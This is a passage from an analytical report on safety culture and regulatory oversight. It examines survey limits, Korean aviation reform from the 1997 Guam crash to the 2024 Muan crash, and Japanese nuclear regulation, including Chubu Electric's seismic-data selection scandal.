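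National culture therefore seems to influence how staff see safety, although the studies do not show that it determines their views. These cultural differences also make international comparisons unfair to some managers. Greece scores 112 for uncertainty avoidance and Denmark 23, so a Greek organisation would tend to look worse than an equally well-managed Danish one. Noort and colleagues propose adjusting the scores for this difference. Adjusted scores make sense for comparing managers, but a regulator also needs the unadjusted ones. If controllers are afraid to report incidents, passengers face the same danger whether the fear comes from national habit or from bad management.

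### What surveys miss

A company's average survey score can mislead because it depends on how many executives and front-line staff reply, and executives tend to give higher ratings. The National Academies add that views differ between professions, shifts and age groups, and that the culture of an oil rig depends more on its many contractors than on the company that hired them. A survey of that company's employees could miss most of the people who do the dangerous work.

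Deferential staff may also give the answer they think their superiors want. *Assessment of workplace safety climate among power sector employees* found that employees of local companies in Pakistan rated management more highly than they rated their fellow workers. The researchers concluded that these employees were afraid to criticise management, even though the survey was anonymous, but could not rule out that the managers deserved the higher ratings. If the researchers are right, the deference that keeps a copilot from correcting a captain can also raise a company's safety score, and the most hierarchical organisations may look better than they are.

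Evidence on whether surveys predict accidents is mixed. According to the National Academies, better safety culture scores are associated with safer behaviour and fewer injuries across many studies, and with fewer gas and oil leaks offshore. However, Leonie Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues find little evidence that such assessments can predict how prone an organisation is to accidents. They cite a case described by Stian Antonsen in which the relationship between the assessment and later critical incidents was the opposite of what one would expect. Surveys may be better at predicting common injuries than rare disasters.

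These weaknesses matter more if a certificate depends on the score. Managers then have a reason to coach staff on the questions, and staff have a reason to go along if they could lose their jobs without the certificate. An auditor can make coaching harder by changing the questions each year and interviewing people chosen at random, but employees can still guess which answers are safe. Checking the answers against behaviour would be better, for example by comparing how many juniors say they would challenge a superior with how many do so in a simulator.

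## Case history: South Korean aviation, 1997 to 2026

South Korean aviation has a long record of outsiders demanding change, so it can show effects inside one country that comparisons between countries can't. Between 1998 and 2001, the country's government, foreign airlines and the US regulator imposed penalties on Korean Air or on the officials who supervised it, and the airline's crashes stopped. The officials later earned high marks for their oversight, but in December 2024 a Jeju Air jet hit a concrete structure that they had wrongly passed in inspections for years.

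### Guam, 1997

Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles short of Guam's airport on 6 August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the captain had to descend in steps, using his distance from a beacon short of the runway. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000) that the captain had briefed and flown the approach badly, and that the first officer and flight engineer had failed to monitor and challenge him. It also blamed the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training, and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had switched off most of a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low.

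The first officer objected too late. An automatic voice called out the minimum height 12 seconds before impact. The first officer proposed a go-around six seconds later, and the captain began one about two seconds after that. If the captain had climbed at the automatic call, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. The captain had earlier descended too soon through two minimum altitudes, and the first officer had not objected either time, although it was his duty to do so. The investigators could not determine why. He may have been unwilling to confront the captain. He may also have missed the errors, because the captain's briefing left out the details and his own chart may have been out of date.

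Korean Air already had the kind of programmes that regulators tend to demand after such a crash. Since December 1986 it had taught crew resource management, using a course adapted from United Airlines that told first officers and flight engineers to challenge the captain. The airline's director of academic training testified that some of them had been hard to teach. Retired captains also briefed each crew before departure, which went beyond what Korean rules required. The one who briefed flight 801's crew did not discuss the broken landing aid or check whether their charts were current.

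Pilots also had to pass simulator checks, but these used the same approaches they had just practised, and the airline did not let instructors vary them. A pass therefore showed only that a pilot could repeat a familiar exercise. None of the exercises involved flying past a distance beacon before reaching the runway, as the Guam approach required.

The national regulator, the Korean Civil Aviation Bureau, had two inspectors for Korean Air's flight operations. They also covered Asiana, the other large Korean airline, and neither was qualified on any aircraft that Korean Air flew. The bureau reported one annual and four quarterly inspections, each lasting a week, and about 40 random ones a year. But the bureau often took the airline's word that the problems were fixed.

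The FAA gave the bureau its top rating in 1996 and inspected Korean Air about 378 times from that year until late 1999. Its inspectors checked records, facilities, aircraft and crews in the United States. They could not have learned how the airline's crews worked together, because they did not assess its training or sit in on its flights.

### The airline's reform

After the Guam crash, Korean Air began an internal safety audit, and in May 1998 it hired Delta Air Lines, its American partner, as a safety consultant. One of Korean Air's foreign captains assessed its older Boeing 747 crews and gave management a report that September. According to Jeziorski and Learmount, two aviation journalists, the report described crews who regularly ignored checklists and skipped speed and altitude checks. It also described former military pilots, about 60 per cent of the flight crew, as a privileged elite.

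Some of the report's findings do not fit the description of Korean Air as a deferential airline. Flight engineers refused to obey captains' instructions, and dispatchers argued with captains about fuel. The airline apparently had too little discipline as well as too little frank discussion, and assertiveness training would address only the second.

When the report leaked onto the internet in March 1999, Korean Air called it "overly critical, non-constructive" (Airline Business, 1999). At the safety board's hearing on Guam, one of the airline's managers had admitted that past management was perhaps too short-term and superficial. The airline later asked the board to delete his remark from the public record. Managers were evidently reluctant to agree in public that they needed the advice they had paid for.

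In October 1998 the government punished Korean Air for a series of bad landings by suspending 138 flights on ten domestic routes for six months, which cost the airline about $30 million in revenue. More landing incidents followed in the spring. On 15 April 1999 a Korean Air cargo jet crashed after take-off from Shanghai, killing all three people on board and several on the ground.

The next day, Delta suspended its code-sharing agreement with Korean Air, under which each airline sold seats on the other's flights. Air France and Air Canada also suspended theirs. South Korea's president, Kim Dae-jung, called the airline a national embarrassment and demanded professional managers. Within a week of the crash, Korean Air had replaced its chairman and president with insiders. The founder resigned as chairman and was succeeded by his son Cho Yang-ho, who had been president. Shim Yi-taek, who had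 worked for the company for 27 years, became president. Jeziorski (1999) reports that the Chos had a reputation for running the company in an authoritarian way.

Shim announced a $200 million safety programme. Among its main changes, the airline:

- gave all simulator training and pilot evaluation to FlightSafety Boeing, an American company, under a five-year contract worth $30 million
- doubled the amount of simulator training, and worked with the University of Texas on a new CRM programme
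- set out to hire about 200 foreign captains, in addition to the 115 it had
- raised the experience required for promotion to captain from 3,000 to 4,000 flying hours
- encouraged go-arounds in bad weather, which some pilots regarded as shameful
- tightened its weather limits and began installing better ground-warning equipment

Outsourcing the evaluations avoided Crossair's problem of in-house examiners, but the contractor was not fully independent. Korean Air chose it, paid it and could end the contract after two years. Like the auditors in Gujarat, the contractor therefore had some reason to avoid offending its client. It also had a reputation to protect with other airlines, which may have helped offset this.

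On 22 December 1999 another Korean Air 747 crashed, less than two minutes after leaving London Stansted. The captain's instrument showed the wings as level while he rolled the aircraft about 90 degrees to the left. *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2003), from the CAA, the British aviation regulator, reports the investigators' finding that the pilots did not respond properly to an automatic warning that their instruments disagreed, even though the flight engineer prompted them. The investigators also found that the first officer either failed to monitor the aircraft's angle or noticed the danger and did not alert the captain.

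All four people on board died. The captain was 57, the first officer 33 and the flight engineer 38, according to Flight Safety Australia's *The bonfire of the inadequacies*. Both junior crew members were at least 19 years younger than the captain, so the age gap alone can't explain why only one of them is known to have warned him. The investigators recommended that Korean Air adapt imported training to Korean culture. Noort, Reader and Gillespie's later findings on crew resource management (CRM) in different countries support this advice.

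The crash came too early to show that the reform had failed. The new simulator training had begun only that July, and the airline did not expect to introduce its new CRM course until January 2000. In 2000 Korean Air hired David Greenberg from Delta to run its flight operations. Gladwell gives Greenberg much of the credit for the recovery, particularly for insisting on fluent English, but the new president, the outside trainers and the stricter promotion rules were in place before he arrived.

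### The sixteen-week downgrade

On 17 August 2001 the FAA lowered South Korea's safety rating to Category 2, which means a country does not meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Korean airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but could not add or change services with their own aircraft. The FAA restored the higher rating on 6 December.

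Both decisions concerned the state's oversight. In its announcement, reproduced in USINFO's *Federal Aviation Administration Lowers Korea's Safety Rating* (2001), the FAA stressed that the assessments do not indicate whether individual airlines are safe. They cover a country's aviation laws and regulations, the number, expertise and guidance of its inspectors, and its certification and surveillance records. Even so, the Los Angeles Times' *Korean Air Says It's on Safe Path to Recovery* (2002) described the upgrade as effectively restoring Korean Air's status as a safe carrier by US standards.

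A determined government can change a good deal of this in sixteen weeks by passing a law, hiring or borrowing qualified inspectors, and writing manuals for them. But new inspectors can't gain years of experience in that time, and the government can't find out whether they will stand up to a powerful airline. Pilots' habits take even longer to change, because most pilots will meet few situations in four months that require them to contradict a captain over something serious.

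The work also took at least seven months, and the sixteen weeks were its last stage. According to Lewis, a journalist at Flight International, the FAA had audited the bureau in May 2001 after an ICAO inspection raised problems. The FAA reportedly found ten concerns outstanding from the previous year, including a shortage of qualified staff and weak supervision of pilot training, and gave the bureau three months to deal with them. Boeing, which stood to lose aircraft orders, had already hired consultants to help. By the time of the downgrade, the bureau had carried out several reforms and begun others.

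The downgrade probably sped up that stage, since the bureau had left the ten concerns unresolved until it faced a penalty. It is less clear that the downgrade improved the bureau's practice. South Korea had held the top rating in 1997, when two unqualified inspectors were assigned to Korean Air, so regaining that rating did not prove that inspections had become effective.

### The record afterwards

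Korean Air's safety record improved by more than luck can easily explain. Gladwell puts its losses from 1988 to 1998 at 4.79 aircraft per million departures, and in 2008 he called its record since 1999 spotless. The Los Angeles Times reported that in 2002 the airline had nearly 400 flights a day, or about 146,000 a year. At that volume and the old loss rate, it would have been expected to lose about 5.6 aircraft from 2000 to 2007. If the risk had not changed, the chance of losing none would have been about 1 in 270 (e⁻⁵·⁶ ≈ 0.0037).

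This does not prove that first officers became more willing to object, because better equipment, stricter weather limits and more simulator practice could have prevented many crashes even if they had stayed as quiet as before. In simulations reported by the NTSB, the improved ground-warning equipment that Korean Air later installed would have alerted the Guam crew about 60 seconds before impact and given pull-up warnings for the last 45 seconds.

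Some direct testimony about the cockpit exists, but it comes from managers. Cho told the Los Angeles Times that asking employees to communicate regardless of rank had brought him many complaints, and that he was "changing their mind-sets". The complaints suggest that staff felt a real demand, but do not show whether staff changed their minds, as Cho believed, or only their behaviour.

The Asiana crash at San Francisco in July 2013, which killed three people, suggests that the change was incomplete, at least at another airline. A captain new to the Boeing 777 was flying under an instructor's supervision when the speed fell too low on the approach. The captain told US investigators that he had found it hard to abandon the landing himself because he felt that the instructor had the authority. A relief first officer sitting behind them did warn that the aircraft was descending too fast.

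In the Asiana crash, one crew member deferred and a more junior one spoke up. In their statement of probable cause, the investigators focused on the mismanaged descent, poor monitoring of the speed and the late go-around, and did not mention hierarchy. They also found that the pilots had not fully understood the aircraft's automation. Asiana had been under the same regulator and the same US downgrade as Korean Air, but not under Korean Air's new managers, so its crash is weak evidence of whether their reform worked.

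The state's ratings also improved, and by 2008 South Korea had one of the highest scores of any country in an ICAO safety audit, according to Paul's *South Korea rose to be a model of safety*. Like the American rating, this audit assessed the national oversight system. The score is good evidence that the government had written international standards into its rules, but not that officials applied them at every airport.

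### Which pressure changed Korean Air

The order of events rules out some explanations and leaves others entangled.

| Possible cause | What happened | What the timing suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training alone | CRM from 1986 | Not enough in that form, since it preceded Guam by almost 11 years |
| Critical audit | Internal report, September 1998 | It told managers what was wrong, but they were still disputing it in April 1999 |
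| Government penalty | Domestic route ban, October 1998 | Accidents continued during the ban, though six months is too short for a fair test |
| Commercial penalty | Partners suspended agreements, April 1999 | New management followed within a week, but so did public criticism from the president |
| New leaders, money and outside trainers | April to July 1999 | They arrived almost together, so their effects cannot be separated |
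| US downgrade | August to December 2001 | Too late to start the airline's reform, but it may have helped to sustain it |

The commercial penalty seems to have changed the pace of reform more than its content. Delta's advisers, the internal report and an earlier set of training changes all came before the Shanghai crash. Bill Hardy, a Canadian captain who became a vice-president at Korean Air, told FlightGlobal that Guam had been a wake-up call and that managers had expected gradual improvement, but "after Shanghai we had to go vertical." Shim said that without improvement the airline would be isolated and unable to survive. Both managers had an interest in appearing resolute, and their accounts can't separate the effect of losing partners from the shock of the crash that caused that loss.

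Delta's position was unusual for an outside assessor. Korean Air paid it for advice under a $15 million deal, which could have made it lenient. But Delta also sold seats on Korean Air's aircraft to its own passengers, and another crash would have damaged its reputation. It had far more access to the airline than an FAA inspector on the tarmac, and it could withdraw the codeshare agreement, which Korean Air badly wanted. Shim hoped in 1999 to have the agreement back by the beginning of 2000. Delta waited until 7 December 2001, the day after the FAA's upgrade, to announce that it would resume codesharing.

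The effects of new leadership cannot be separated from those of new money either. Shim could change what managers rewarded because he had $200 million to spend, and the money might have achieved little under a president who ignored safety. Schein would emphasise the leaders and Hopkins the enforced changes in conduct, but Korean Air introduced both at once. Its history shows that a hierarchical company can become much safer within a few years, but not that a regulator could get the same result from a training standard, since the airline also risked losing its partners and its international business.

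### The concrete at Muan airport

On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed at Muan without its landing gear down, slid off the runway and hit the concrete base of a localiser, an antenna that guides aircraft during landing. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. Investigators found signs that birds had struck both engines.

As of late August 2026, the authorities had not announced a formal cause of the crash, according to *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WSB. In 2025 the accident board had planned to announce that the pilots had switched off the less damaged engine. If they did switch it off, it would matter whether either pilot noticed and objected, but both flight recorders stopped about four minutes before the crash. The crash is therefore not yet evidence for or against a change in cockpit practice.

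There is much more evidence about the concrete navigation structure that the Jeju Air plane hit. Under international standards, such a structure should break apart easily when an aircraft hits it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Transport Ministry admits navigation structure involved in fatal Jeju Air crash* (2026) quotes an opposition lawmaker as saying that a simulation for the accident board found everyone on board would probably have survived if the structure had not been there.

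The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, published its findings in March 2026. The transport ministry had wrongly approved 14 localiser structures at eight airports, AsiaOne (2026) reports, and for up to 22 years its certificates and regular inspections had recorded that they met the standard. At Muan the ministry had chosen a concrete embankment to save money on earthworks. SBS's *감사원 "무안공항, 제대로 된 검토 없이 콘크리트 보강"…국토부·공항공사 5명 징계 요구*, a Korean broadcaster's account of the audit, describes how the structure passed one check after another:

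1. In 2003 the ministry had the base built without reviewing whether it would break on impact.
2. In 2007 the state-owned airport operator asked for improvements, but nobody made them.
3. In 2020 the operator's staff ordered a new design and specified that the designers must consider breakability. They then accepted a design that left this out.
4. In 2022 regional ministry officials approved the plan. Before the new installation went into use, officials tested only its radio signal.
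5. In November 2023 the contractors asked to thicken the outer wall by 40 centimetres to make construction easier. The operator's staff agreed orally, without a review.

Deference is only part of the explanation. The operator raised a concern with the more powerful ministry in 2007, and the ministry failed to act. But officials told SBS that the later work went through a communications department that regarded it as an antenna replacement and had no expertise in structures. A course on speaking up would not have helped staff who did not recognise the danger.

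The approvals are a clear case of decoupling, and they overlapped with the country's international success. Muan airport opened in 2007, a year before the high ICAO score. The ministry first argued that its rule on breakable structures did not take effect until 2010, but in January 2026 it accepted that the base should have been modified during the 2020 upgrade. An ICAO auditor could have found the rules and inspection records in good order without learning that inspectors were passing concrete as breakable.

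### Practice in the oversight body

Outsiders had tested and retrained Korean Air's pilots. The 2001 reforms gave the oversight body better rules and more staff, but the Muan inspections suggest that nobody tested its inspectors' work in the same way. An inspector's mistake is also harder to notice than a pilot's, because an unsafe structure can stand for decades before an aircraft hits it.

The state audit found similar weaknesses elsewhere, according to Asia Business Daily's *감사원 "무안공항 둔덕 구조적 안전부실"…전국 공항·항공사 취약점 30건 적발*. Over five years, the ministry had investigated only two of 59 safety events involving the country's most common type of airliner engine. The unit responsible had two dedicated staff. Muan airport trusted its records in the way Power's theory predicts. An environmental assessment had counted 35,000 Baikal teal, a migratory duck, but the airport rated the risk from them as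 zero because staff had not caught or chased off any inside the airport, or recorded a collision with one there.

The compulsory training syllabus also did not properly cover four kinds of emergency, including belly landings, bird strikes and the failure of all engines. Over five years, eight Korean airlines carried out an average of 14.4 per cent of the training for these emergencies, and none practised belly landings. As at Guam, pilots could meet every formal requirement without having practised the situation they later faced. The audit does not establish that such practice would have saved the Jeju Air flight.

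The state auditor's findings show what a more independent check can uncover, although the auditor examined the problem only after 179 people had died in the crash. It did not have to defend the ministry's earlier approvals, and it commissioned its own structural analysis. It also tested the ministry's post-crash plan to replace seven of the concrete bases with light steel frames, and found that the steel could pierce an aircraft and injure passengers. According to SBS, the ministry then changed its designs.

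Police have since asked prosecutors to charge seven ministry officials with falsifying official documents. They allege that the officials helped produce statements after the crash that wrongly said the localisers complied with the rules. The accident board was also part of the ministry in January 2026, so it was investigating a crash in which the ministry's decisions were at issue. In 2000, the NTSB had criticised the lack of an independent investigation body.

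Reported spending on aviation safety more than doubled in 2025, from 6.2 to 13.3 trillion won, according to *지난해 항공사 ′안전 투자′ 두 배 넘게 늘었다…올해 17조 계획* (정, 2026). But the ministry had widened the definition to include all new aircraft and the cost of employing pilots and cabin crew. New aircraft and safety-related staff together cost about 7.3 trillion won, slightly more than the increase. Some of this would have counted under the old definition, so spending by that definition may also have risen, but the headline figures aren't enough to tell by how much.

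Since 2022 officials have issued more than 2,200 corrective orders and recommendations to Korean airlines, but it remains hard to confirm whether the airlines fixed the problems on time, according to Edaily's *제주항공 참사 이듬해에도 증원 ‘0’…항공안전감독관 4년간 제자리* (2026). The ministry added no inspector posts even in the year after the Jeju Air crash, although in March 2026 it promised a large increase, as 정 (2026) reported in *정부·12개 항공사 CEO, 하계 스케줄 앞두고 항공안전 간담회 개최*. The airlines may well have met most of the deadlines. But in 1997 the regulator was already relying on Korean Air to report its own corrections, and more inspectors will not solve that problem unless they go back to check that the corrections were made.

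## Case history: Japanese nuclear power after Fukushima

After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, rewrote the safety standards and made every reactor pass a new review before it could run again. It also took oversight away from the ministry that promoted the industry. Even so, staff at Chubu Electric, a utility in central Japan, misled the new regulator for more than a decade about how strongly an earthquake could shake their plant.

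### The parliamentary commission and the cultural explanation

In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric, which ran the Fukushima plants. The regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all electricity there. In the 1990s, officials had asked the operators to write the justification for not requiring protection against long power cuts.

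In a preface to the English edition, Kurokawa traced the disaster to habits of Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and "reluctance to question authority". He thought that other Japanese people in those posts might well have done the same. The Japanese edition did not contain this passage.

Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who specialises in Japan, objected in the Financial Times that blaming culture was a cop-out. If culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility, including the named executives and officials who had ignored the tsunami risk. The Onagawa plant, further up the coast, supports his objection. Tohoku Electric had built it almost 15 metres above the sea after one of the company's engineers insisted on a high site, and it survived a tsunami of about 13 metres. Japan's power distance score of 54 is also lower than South Korea's or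 France's, so the survey data give no reason to think Japanese people are unusually deferential.

The commission's two explanations call for different remedies. The government concentrated on collusion, which a parliament can break up by making the regulator independent of the industry, rather than on people's reluctance to question authority, which legislation cannot correct.

### The reform, step by step

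1. **A new regulator, September 2012.** The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), led by five commissioners, replaced an agency that had belonged to the industry ministry. The commissioners make decisions independently of ministers, and the law in principle stops their officials from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.
2. **New standards, July 2013.** Operators had to allow for larger earthquakes and tsunamis, add backup power and prepare for a meltdown. The standards apply to existing reactors as well as new ones.
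3. **Review before restart.** The NRA has to approve a reactor's basic design, its detailed design and its operating rules, and then checks the finished work on site. The operator does the calculations, and the NRA questions them, mostly in public meetings.
4. **A new inspection system, April 2020.** Inspectors used to work through checklists on dates that the operators knew in advance. They can now go almost anywhere in a plant and ask for any document at any time. They grade problems by colour, from green to red, and a bad grade leads to more inspections.
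5. **Peer assessment, from November 2012.** The utilities founded the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, which modelled its assessments on those of the US industry. Teams from the World Association of Nuclear Operators and the IAEA also assess Japanese plants.

The 2013 standards and the restart review deal almost entirely with geology, equipment and procedures. The reform addressed safety culture through other measures. NRA commissioners have held regular talks with the heads of the utilities since October 2014, according to minutes published by the agency (原子力規制委員会, 2021). In 2015 the NRA adopted a declaration on its own safety culture, and rules that took effect with the 2020 inspections require operators to foster a healthy safety culture. Peer assessors also look at leadership and teamwork. But a company's income depended on the restart review, in which officials mainly examined whether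 its figures were sound, not whether its engineers had described their work honestly.

### The order against Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

The first severe case under the new inspection system was at Tokyo Electric's (TEPCO's) Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on the Sea of Japan coast. In September 2020 an operator used a colleague's ID card to enter the control room. According to TEPCO, he got staff to re-register him at the identity check. Company guards and contract guards each failed to respond properly at their own checkpoints. TEPCO concluded that the deepest cause was a belief that employees could not be a threat, a good example of a shared assumption in Schein's sense.

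In January 2021 a contractor at Tokyo Electric's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant accidentally damaged equipment for detecting intruders, and the regulator asked about the rest of the system. Many detectors had been out of order for long periods, and staff had assumed that their substitute measures were good enough. Repairs taking more than three days began to appear in the 2016 financial year, and those taking more than 30 days became more common from 2019. The company's two Fukushima plants repaired their detectors promptly. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had older equipment and more of it, but the contrast also shows how much practice can vary between sites with the same owner and national culture.

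The NRA gave the detector failures its worst grade, red, in March 2021. In April it banned Tokyo Electric from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. The order applied until the NRA was satisfied that the plant could return to ordinary inspections, so the company could not end it just by submitting a plan. Tokyo Electric introduced biometric checks, replaced detectors and strengthened its security staff while inspectors watched the results. In May 2023 the NRA decided that four problems remained and kept the ban. It lifted the ban on 27 December 2023, after commissioners had visited the plant, questioned the company's president and reconsidered whether Tokyo Electric was fit to run a nuclear plant.

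The ban lasted 32 months, compared with 16 weeks for South Korea's aviation downgrade, so inspectors had time to see whether new routines held up. Their observations are better evidence of changed practice than revised manuals, but do not establish that guards now think differently about their colleagues, since the guards knew that inspectors were watching and that the company's restart depended on what they saw. Tokyo Electric restarted the plant's Unit 6 in January 2026, the company's first reactor restart since the Fukushima accident. It stopped the reactor about a day later because of a control-rod alarm and started it again in February.

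### How Chubu chose its earthquakes

Chubu's only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, stands about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where scientists expect a huge earthquake. The company shut the plant in May 2011 at the government's request. It applied to restart Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015.

Chubu first had to settle the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant must withstand. A higher figure can mean expensive reinforcement. *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, by CNIC, a citizens' group critical of nuclear power, reproduces an older assessment of Hamaoka's equipment at 800 gal (a unit of ground acceleration). The paper flags components that were already at two-thirds or more of their limit, because an increase to 1,200 gal might take them past it, although stress doesn't rise in exact proportion.

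Simulations of an earthquake contain random elements, so each run produces a different wave. Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 waves for each case and used the one closest to their average. The company's own interim account, 中部電力's *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), describes two other methods:

- **Choosing among sets.** Staff generated many sets of 20 waves, for example 100 sets, and picked the set whose representative wave suited them. They were doing this by 2012 at the latest.
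- **Choosing the wave first.** From 2018, staff put all the waves into a spreadsheet, 2,000 of them in the same example, and looked for one that stayed within the design curve. They then picked 19 others that made it look like the average.

Choosing among sets can change the result greatly, even if no one fabricates data. If, for illustration, the strength of the representative waves followed a bell curve, the weakest of 100 would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. An official who saw only the chosen set would find 20 genuine simulations and a representative wave that was the closest to their average. Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineer and former senior official at the regulator, has said that such selection from thousands of runs is very difficult to detect.

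By March 2026 Chubu had not worked out how much its choices had altered the result. The lawyers who later investigated suspected that the company had underestimated the shaking, but they did not say this of every case. 岡田 (2026) notes in *中部電力･不正の背後に｢原発再稼働｣への固執､調査報告書が指摘した｢独自の正当化理論｣…異論許さず不祥事の温床に* that they also avoided words such as "fabrication". Their report does, however, describe staff repeatedly and "artificially" selecting waves.

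Chubu staff began using the second method after the NRA made stricter demands. At a meeting in May 2018, NRA officials told Chubu to include a fault close to the site and to assume that local earthquakes could begin nearer the surface. Chubu raised the upper edge of the earthquake zone from a depth of eight kilometres to five and had to repeat its calculations. Staff looked through the new sets, found no representative wave that suited them, and began picking the wave directly.

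### Warnings that went back to the accused

At the same meeting in May 2018, the NRA complained that evidence kept going missing from Chubu's documents and asked for better quality control. Chubu responded in June by having experienced engineers from outside the earthquake team check the documents, and later presented this to the NRA as an improvement. 東洋経済オンライン's *中部電力の原発データ不正を生んだ｢独自の正当化理論｣という病､高木仁三郎氏が遺した｢対抗的専門家｣の挑戦* reports that the checkers kept giving accurate warnings. But no rule required whoever approved a document to confirm that the team had dealt with the checkers' comments. In August 2018, somebody in the department pointed out that the documents did not explain how the team selected waves. Others repeated the point over the following years, but the documents stayed the same.

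In 2019, an employee filed a complaint through the internal whistleblowing system. The department planned not to deal with the complaint properly and told Satoru Katsuno, then Chubu's president. Jiji Press's *「経営層が審査遅延を叱責」＝担当者不適切行為の要因に* says the investigators found no active approval by Katsuno, but thought he should have judged the matter more carefully.

A second complaint, in January 2021, was handled worse. *中部電力・浜岡原発、内部通報の後にまた隠蔽 会長・社長は退任しても「特別顧問」へ* (寒天, 2026) describes what happened, based on the investigators' report. The helpline office asked the accused department to investigate itself. When the department found that some of the data it needed to support its official explanation did not exist, it created them and included some of the created data in its findings. According to an internal email in February, the most important thing was to prevent the whistleblower from going to the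 NRA or other outsiders. On 4 March the helpline office told the whistleblower that it had found no compliance problem.

The regulator was in close contact with Chubu throughout. Its officials drafted a quarterly inspection report on Hamaoka the same month as that email. On 9 April the commissioners met Chubu's president and its head of nuclear power and, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's minutes, invited them to describe their efforts to improve safety at the plant.

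Chubu could easily have satisfied an auditor. It had an anonymous helpline with internal and external contacts and a published flow chart, and it had added independent checkers at the regulator's request. Its own auditors mostly checked that people followed the rules, without asking whether the rules were adequate or considering that colleagues might cheat. A course on speaking up would not have addressed the main problem, because several people had spoken up and their superiors had dismissed what they said.

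### A tip, and a request for the originals

The NRA broadly accepted the ground-motion figure in September 2023, more than nine years after the first application (The Japan News, 2026). In February 2025 the regulator received a tip through a public-interest reporting system under the nuclear reactor law, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*.

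Officials contacted Chubu in May and held four meetings with it by the end of October. After the first meeting, the department told the president that it could explain everything technically. The investigators found that staff meanwhile overwrote data to hide the selection and gave the regulator new material supporting a procedure they had not followed. On 30 October the NRA asked to see the original reports from the contractors who had run the simulations. Within four weeks the department admitted to Chubu's compliance office that one of these reports showed staff choosing among sets, and that the department had no reasonable explanation. Chubu informed the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026.

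The NRA suspended the review, ordered the company to report in detail and sent five officials to its headquarters on 26 January. The Straits Times' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* reports that the commissioners discussed refusing a restart or even revoking the plant's permit.

The estimated number of improper assessments grew during the year. In March, Chubu confirmed selection among sets in 105 of 225 suspect assessments and the second method in three, although staff had said in interviews that they used it in 80. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), the outside lawyers' report in September found improper practice in at least 208. The lawyers could not judge the other 17 because records were missing.

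### Pressure from above

The lawyers who investigated found that from 2017 Katsuno and other executives repeatedly criticised staff over delays, but they found no order to cheat. The shutdown cost Chubu about 240 billion yen a year at 2025 fuel prices. One executive complained that progress was "completely different" from what staff had predicted, and Katsuno said in 2018 that the company was simply not trying hard enough. The lawyers concluded that fear of such reprimands contributed to the staff's policy of not disclosing anything the NRA might question.

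The executives were partly reacting to bad information. According to 聯合新聞網's summary of Japanese coverage, *濱岡核電廠竄改數據*, the department had not fully told them how severe the NRA's criticism was, and had itself drawn up unrealistic schedules. Its staff therefore promised dates they could not meet, took the blame when they missed them, and had even more reason to keep bad news from their superiors and the regulator.

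The staff acted partly out of fear, but they also thought they were doing the right thing. The lawyers described a "justification theory of their own" among the staff, who believed that Hamaoka was safe anyway, that the NRA's demands were unconvincing and that the plant had to restart early at any cost. The same few specialists had done the work for more than ten years, so hardly anyone else could test these beliefs. Schein would call this a shared assumption. It resembles the belief of Tokyo Electric's guards that an employee could not be a threat, except that Chubu's engineers defended theirs against repeated objections.

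### Resignations and the improvement plan

On 14 September 2026 Chubu announced that it would withdraw both applications and that its president, Kingo Hayashi, and Katsuno, by then chairman, would resign. Another former president, the senior adviser Akihisa Mizuno, also left. Chubu planned to keep Hayashi and Katsuno on as special advisers from the day after they stepped down. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that Hayashi said the company would eventually apply again.

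On 6 November, the industry ministry ordered Chubu to improve its operations. It was only the fourth such order to a major electric utility. Chubu submitted its plan on 26 November and penalised 13 people. It asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay, required a former head of the department to return half of two years' pay, and asked two employees to resign, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) and CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. It did not punish Hayashi, because investigators had not confirmed that he was directly involved.

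日本時事新聞's *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出 浜岡の地震動不正で元役員7人に報酬返納を要請* (2026) reports that the plan contains 36 measures under 12 headings and that an outside committee will check progress. Chubu promises to reform its culture and strengthen its whistleblowing system, and it is looking for a chairman from outside the company. Some of this is promising, since a helpline that no longer sends complaints to the accused would fix a specific fault. But Chubu also added expert checkers in 2018, who made no difference because managers could ignore them. The outside committee will need to see what checkers and whistleblowers say and how managers respond to each comment, because it would learn very little from a count of completed measures.

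### Whether strict review bred the deception

Japan may have tightened the review without changing how companies worked, and so given them a stronger reason to deceive. The events of 2018 support this reading. The NRA demanded harsher assumptions in May, when executives were already angry about delays, and staff adopted a more blatant method. The case also fits Bromley and Powell's warning about strict rules, because producing documents that satisfied the reviewers had become a goal in itself.

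The starting date is a serious problem for this reading. Staff were choosing among sets by 2012 at the latest, before the new standards came into force and before Chubu applied for a restart, so the review can't explain why the practice began, though it can explain why it got worse.

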